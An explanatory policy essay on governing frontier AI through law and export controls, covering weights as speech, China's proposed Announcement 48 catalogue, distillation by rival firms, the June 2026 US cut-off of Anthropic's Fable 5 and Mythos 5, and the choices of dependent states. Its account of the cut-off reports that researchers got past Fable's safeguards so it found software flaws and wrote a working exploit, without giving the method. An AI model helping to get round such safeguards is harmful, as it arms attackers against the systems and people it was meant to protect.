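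Weights are a harder First Amendment case than source code, because programmers write and read code, while an automated process produces weights, which look like noise to a reader. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still regard restricting a model's open release, or access to it, as a form of prior restraint, since a release usually includes code and documentation, and users want the model largely because it writes text.

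Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not its ideas. The government could argue the same about a model that breaks into networks. It would have a weaker argument for restricting every model above a certain size, because most uses of those models are harmless.

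Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Since a 1965 film censorship case, such protections have usually required the licensing office to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wants to forbid publication, and to bear the burden of proof. These requirements seem sensible even if weights turn out not to be speech, because developers would know when to expect an answer and officials would have to say what they feared. However, a short deadline would leave less time for testing.

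In March 1979 the U.S. government won a prior-restraint order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. A court might likewise agree that a model is dangerous enough to block its release, but be unable to do anything useful after the first copy gets out.

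A foreign developer, such as a company in Beijing, can't claim First Amendment rights for what it does in China, but Americans may have a right to receive what it publishes. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Nobody knows whether a court would extend that reasoning to model weights.

### China's Announcement 48

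China has fewer legal problems of this kind. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's Announcement 48 of 16 October, proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal writes that the proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

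The proposed bans include AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents used in such systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it exceeded certain benchmarks. The licence requirement would also cover some chip designs, methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and software that translates China's minority languages.

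The draft's central item for the best models covers their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A model qualifies if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities. ChinaTalk considers the parameter threshold a better measure of China's best models than the training threshold, because developers short of chips often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by stopping just short of two trillion. The ranking test is so loose that almost any successful model might qualify, since rankings differ and the draft doesn't name a ranking body.

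Under a separate test, models trained on "important" data, a broader class than core data, would need a licence unless such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer met several other conditions. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is still 30 billion. Data that the public can lawfully obtain would not count.

When it published the proposal, China's Ministry of Commerce explained that how a model leaves the country matters as much as what it can do.

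| How foreigners get a licence-controlled model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They download weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | Licence, normally automatic |
| The developer installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The developer installs it on other infrastructure abroad | Ordinary licence |
| They send requests to the developer's service, or use its app | Outside the controls |
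| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |

China's approach, in the fifth row, is the reverse of what the United States did in June, when it restricted access to models that never left Anthropic's computers. China keeps the weights at home but lets the developer earn money from foreigners. This protects know-how well but does less to prevent misuse, because a foreign hacker can also send requests to a service in Shanghai.

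The comment period on these changes ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposed on 3 December. But an interim registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of it. They must also register transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such an interim system.

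Lawyers disagree about some of what companies must register. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The proposal has not stopped open releases. Nineteen days after registration began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Why a state that gained from openness would restrict it

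Chinese companies won foreign users by giving away their model weights, so the proposal surprised many of those users. Beijing had been moving towards it for months. In July the Commerce Ministry was reportedly discussing limits on exports of weights and training data with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In a Shanghai speech that month, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source and also warned about AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

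Openness makes more sense for a follower than for a leader. A company well behind gives away little that its rivals want, and gains users, reputation and outside help. As its models approach the frontier, rivals can learn more from them, and criminals can do more with them. Analysts cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, make a related point that China used to rely on importing technology but now exports it as well, so it has core technologies to lose.

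The ministry officially cites safety, saying that terrorists or other hostile groups might get hold of AI that writes malicious code and that AI must remain under human control. The items on malicious code and on finding software flaws fit this explanation. The items on chip design and cluster management look more like attempts to protect industrial secrets. ChinaTalk quotes Xi as saying in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Beijing may not see much difference between the two aims.

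Beijing also wants to keep Chinese AI companies from being sold to foreign buyers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a sale like that would need an export licence even if the company had moved its head office abroad.

Controls also offer bargaining power. In recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies that other countries need from China, such as rare-earth processing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its models, but is not doing so. The threat is weaker than with rare earths, because a foreign company that has downloaded a model can keep it. But Beijing can withhold the next version, which a company that has built its products on Chinese models will want within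 months.

An automatic licence therefore places little burden on Chinese developers now and gives the government a list of what is about to be exported. If relations with Washington get worse, officials can start refusing applications without writing new rules. That possibility makes Chinese models less attractive to cautious foreign customers, which may be one reason the ministry stressed that most AI technology would remain free to export.

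### Answers as exports

Export law already covers some model outputs. If an American engineer e-mails a controlled missile design to someone in Yemen, the engineer has exported technical data and needs a licence, even though nothing physical has moved. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably produce such information, and that the law is badly suited to them.

Export rules depend on a known sender, a known recipient and a document that a lawyer can examine before it is sent. A model writes a different answer for every user, and the developer may not know who or where the user is. The Yemeni rocket group spread its work with Claude over many sessions, and a single piece of guidance code may look like a student's homework. No export office could examine millions of answers a day. In practice, the developer's filters block or allow each answer within seconds, with no government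 official involved.

### Legal measures against distillation

Rivals also want to train their own models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July, and three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies by name in September. As of early December, the United States does not appear to have penalized anyone for distillation.

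Fedasiuk distinguishes distillation, which he would leave legal, from gaining access by deception. Breaking a company's terms of service alone is usually a civil matter, but using invented identities and purpose-built systems to get around security controls can be a crime under wire fraud and computer abuse laws. A law signed in January 2023 also directs the president to sanction foreigners behind significant thefts of American trade secrets.

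He has a practical reason for drawing the line at fraud. Nobody could enforce a ban on the technique, because any customer can save a model's answers and train on them later. A ban that did work would mostly protect two or three leading American companies from competition, including from smaller American developers.

An effective punishment is hard to find. An American court can convict Chinese engineers, but they won't appear for trial. Fedasiuk contrasts this with Anthropic, which trained on pirated books, was sued in an American court and paid $1.5 billion. No court could make Moonshot pay Anthropic. People who sell false accounts may be easier to punish if they live in countries that cooperate with the United States.

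The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which bars others from supplying it with controlled American goods without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that the department used the list in November against Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six related firms, but that case concerned chips it suspected were going to China. A listed AI developer would mainly lose access to chips, which American rules already largely keep from Chinese companies. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but eighteen months later Zhipu was collecting Claude's answers through false accounts, and it has since published one of the best open models for hacking.

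Financial sanctions would hurt more, because banks and customers in many countries would stop dealing with the company. The sanctions would also harm American businesses that use its models. The law behind most American sanctions does not let the president block the import of "informational materials" such as books and films, and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped a ban on TikTok. If weights count as informational materials, Americans could keep downloading a sanctioned company's models but could not pay it for anything. Fedasiuk accepts that sanctions can't withdraw a model that is already public, but he wants them as a punishment that might deter the next campaign.

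A deterrent works only if companies that don't cheat can expect to avoid punishment. That requires reliable proof of who cheated, and for now most of it is in the records of the American companies making the accusations. Publishing those records would let outsiders check the accusations, but it would also show future cheats how Anthropic detects them.

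## Control of access, and the states that depend on it

A government may be unable to punish a foreign company for copying a closed model's answers, but it can order the model's developer to stop supplying that company. Customers of a closed model cannot use it without the developer, whose computers produce every answer. Buyers of weapons depend less on their supplier. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, and although Washington then cut off spare parts, Iran kept some of them flying for more than 40 years. Someone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it without anything further from its developer.

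Buying access through another firm's cloud platform doesn't help either. In June 2026, companies that used Anthropic's newest models this way lost them at the same moment as Anthropic's direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the legal duty fell on Anthropic itself, and that most customers had no claim under their contracts.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code that exploited one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

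At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Nigerian site News Times. That term covers nearly everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

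Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, as the government could vet a short list of users but not the public.

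On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing them.

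### What was legally new

The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Rozenshtein's legal analysis depends on what the government claims to control. Weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's computers, so a control on weights alone would affect only the foreign employees who work with them. Some of the model's answers may also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Access to the model as a whole is much harder to call an export. Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls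 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

The department could reply that letting a rival question the model amounts to handing it over, because the rival can use the answers to distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. When a foreigner in the United States receives software, the rules treat only the source code, which programmers write, as an export. They exempt the version that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make receiving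 the software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

The letter's stated grounds were also unusual. One was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an expert told Reuters the department had never used this power. The other was a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for cutting off Canada and France. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

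The order could still influence other companies. On 2 June President Trump had asked for a system in which developers would voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that path. That threat makes the system only partly voluntary. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

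### What Chinese subsidiaries could buy

In July the Financial Times found a large gap in these controls. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to China's armed forces, but the list doesn't forbid selling them AI services. American rules restricted access from China but did not broadly cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*, 2026).

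OpenAI argued in its defence that nationality alone should not decide who gets access. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, it blocks users in mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them for misuse, and it had suspended users connected with Alibaba after detecting possible distillation. One advantage of this policy is that a known customer is easier to watch than one of thousands of false accounts, but monitoring catches misuse only after the model has answered. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries at all, though its ban did not stop Alibaba from using Claude.

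The gap makes the June order look poorly targeted. For 19 days a Canadian hospital could not use Fable, while American law allowed an Alibaba subsidiary to buy other leading American models in Singapore. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the November rule on remote access as a threat to the region's data-centre boom. But the rule covers chips, which a company doesn't need to rent if it buys a model's answers.

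### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state gains power when a global network runs through companies under its control. The state can shut rivals out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European sanctions and American pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, and Iran then struggled to get paid for its exports.

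The supplier of a closed model can both cut off its customers and monitor their requests. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It has since promised to tell the American government about significant patterns of misuse. A foreign ministry that uses Fable therefore leaves a month of its requests within reach of American courts.

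A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connection to thousands of other banks, while a ministry that replaces Claude with another model can still work with everyone it worked with before. American control over models therefore rests on their quality and the computing power behind them, and weakens whenever someone else offers a model nearly as good. It is strongest in an emergency, because a state cannot stockpile answers to questions that have not come up yet, whereas Germany could live off its nitrate stocks for a while in 1914.

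Farrell and Newman were writing about coercion, but in June Washington demanded nothing from its allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the order may have reflected a real security concern and was not aimed at Europe. That seems right about the motive, but states that lost access to the model as a side effect still learned that Washington could cut them off deliberately.

### The precedent of satellite navigation

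The US military built GPS and for years deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. It stopped doing this in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the possibility of denial was enough to make others spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington.

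GPS is a good guide to what dependent states will want, but a poorer one to what they can achieve. Galileo did not start offering services until the end of 2016. The delay was tolerable because the target hardly moved, and a position accurate to a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2000. A frontier model is a moving target. If its cost doubles every year, which is the low end of the growth that Woodward and Rogoyski give, a state that spends five years preparing to match today's frontier will face one that costs

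2⁵ = 32

times as much. Repeating today's results will have become far cheaper by then, so the state could easily build an old model but would struggle to build a leading one.

Phones now use several satellite navigation systems at once, so losing one matters little. A state can get some of the same protection by preparing to switch between models, which costs much less than building a frontier model.

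### The choices of dependent states

Every state except the United States and China depends to some degree on frontier models made elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski set out what these states can do and roughly what it costs.

| Choice | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Mainly political concessions | A later government can break the promise |
| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips and usually the models come from abroad |
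| Keeping open models as a fallback | Free to download; a few million dollars to adapt one to a national language | Later versions, which Beijing may withhold |
| Pooling capacity with other states | A share of billions; a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion | Imported chips, and disputes over who comes first in a crisis |
| Training a frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Still dependent on foreign chips, and soon out of date |

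Guaranteed access is the only cheap way for dependent states to keep using the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want these states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier cuts them off. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an agreement on a large AI campus. A state can bargain harder if it has something to withhold, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines.

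A supplier could make its promise of continued access more convincing by placing a copy of the model's weights in an ally's secure data centre, so that a letter from Washington would no longer be enough to stop the service. But each copy would give thieves another target, which is a good reason for the developer to refuse.

**Running models at home** protects a government's questions from foreign eyes and keeps the service going if a supplier withdraws. The hardware for a modest service is affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. At $5 per chip-hour, renting that many for a year costs

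64 × 5 × 8,760 ≈ $2.8 million

so ten such installations, perhaps enough for a small country's ministries and power companies, would cost about $28 million. The state would also have to pay for staff, security and testing.

Britain has gone much further, committing £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. A £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer. Yet Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying a decent fallback and the ability to judge models, but can't buy continued access to American ones.

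Domestic data centres also need chips from abroad. After the United States announced licence rules for chips going to Singapore and four other countries, Singapore began in November to seek what CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) calls trusted access to AI infrastructure. Chips already in a data centre would at least keep running after a ban on new ones.

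Open models are the only fallback that no government can switch off, if the state has stored the weights and has the machines to run them. They are good enough for much of what a government needs. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs to make first rarely require a frontier model. But they consider this a minimum capability rather than parity, since attackers may be using better models.

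The best open models are Chinese, so this choice trades some dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing. Singapore's national language model, SEA-LION, is now built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is K2 Think from the Emirates, according to National Law Review. Beijing can't take these models back, but China's proposed export rules would let it delay the export of later ones. Washington could also make Chinese models legally risky for companies that do business in America. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of the model files, because a government can close a download site as easily as a paid service.

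Pooling resources helps small states buy equipment that none could afford alone. The European Union planned four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, and in November Xinhua reported that the number had risen to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion. European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, which raises the cost of every training run. The Emirates have financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. American chip rules still apply to both the European and Indian projects.

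*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control. Much of that money will reduce dependence less than the name implies. About 70 per cent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A national data centre full of American chips mostly moves dependence from software to hardware.

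For most states it makes more sense to combine several of these choices. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open model at home, with regular tests of the switch from one to another. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that Washington cuts off access and a 5 per cent chance that Beijing does. A second American supplier adds little protection, because the same decision could remove both. With one supplier from each country, the chance of losing both in the same year is

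0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or once in 400 years, if the two governments act independently. They might not, since a crisis between them could lead both to restrict exports.

### Protecting the lead or losing customers

Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use Fable and Mythos, as Lutnick's first letter made clear. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the bypass could turn Fable into something like a working cyberweapon, and that the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* discusses another possible reason for the order, a report from a single source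 that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic's evidence is a serious problem for this account. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model that a foreign intelligence service could download. Anthropic is hardly neutral, but more than 100 security specialists also disputed the danger. The government's best reply is that officials had to judge what a bypass might reveal next, and Fable's safeguards restricted access to the strongest hacking model then in existence. That could justify a short pause while experts examined the report. It doesn't explain why the pause should have applied to a nurse in Toronto but, on paper, not to one in Texas.

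Critics of the order worry more about trust. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm American AI companies as well as foreign economies. The Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that improvised controls could help China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The order also undermined Trump's programme to sell American chips and models abroad as a package. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme no longer seemed to matter to decision-makers.

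This worry has some historical support. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict rules encouraged buyers of night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption to look elsewhere. He doesn't think selling freely is safe either, because some of the exports would reach China and Russia. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. He remembers that Europeans immediately began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the distrust has lasted. Yet American companies still supply most of Europe's cloud computing, so angry customers may take a long time to leave if the alternatives are worse.

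It is too early to see a clear effect of the ban on AI sales. Chinese models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter rose from about 61 per cent in the middle of 2026 to 73 per cent in early December. CEPA argues that the ban made open models more attractive, which may explain some of the increase. But Chinese models also improved a great deal in those months, they are cheap, and their share had been growing long before June.

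Whether a cut-off protects the American lead depends on who loses access. Keeping a model from Alibaba denies a rival training examples and help with research, whereas cutting off a French bank only loses revenue that could have paid for the next model. The June order cut off both kinds of customer, but left Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary free to buy from OpenAI and Google. A narrower order against Chinese-owned customers would have protected more of the lead at much less cost, although some would have evaded it by using false accounts.

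The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require that any emergency order follow public criteria, rest on a written finding of broad and continuing harm, be reported to congressional committees within 48 hours, and end after 30 days unless the government has new evidence. The time limit would have changed little in June, because the order lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because it would have forced the government to explain what made Fable more harmful than models that stayed on sale. Woodward and Rogoyski would also let allied security agencies, power companies and emergency teams keep their access during a general cut-off. To do that, a developer has to know in advance who those customers are, and on the evening of 12 June Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American.
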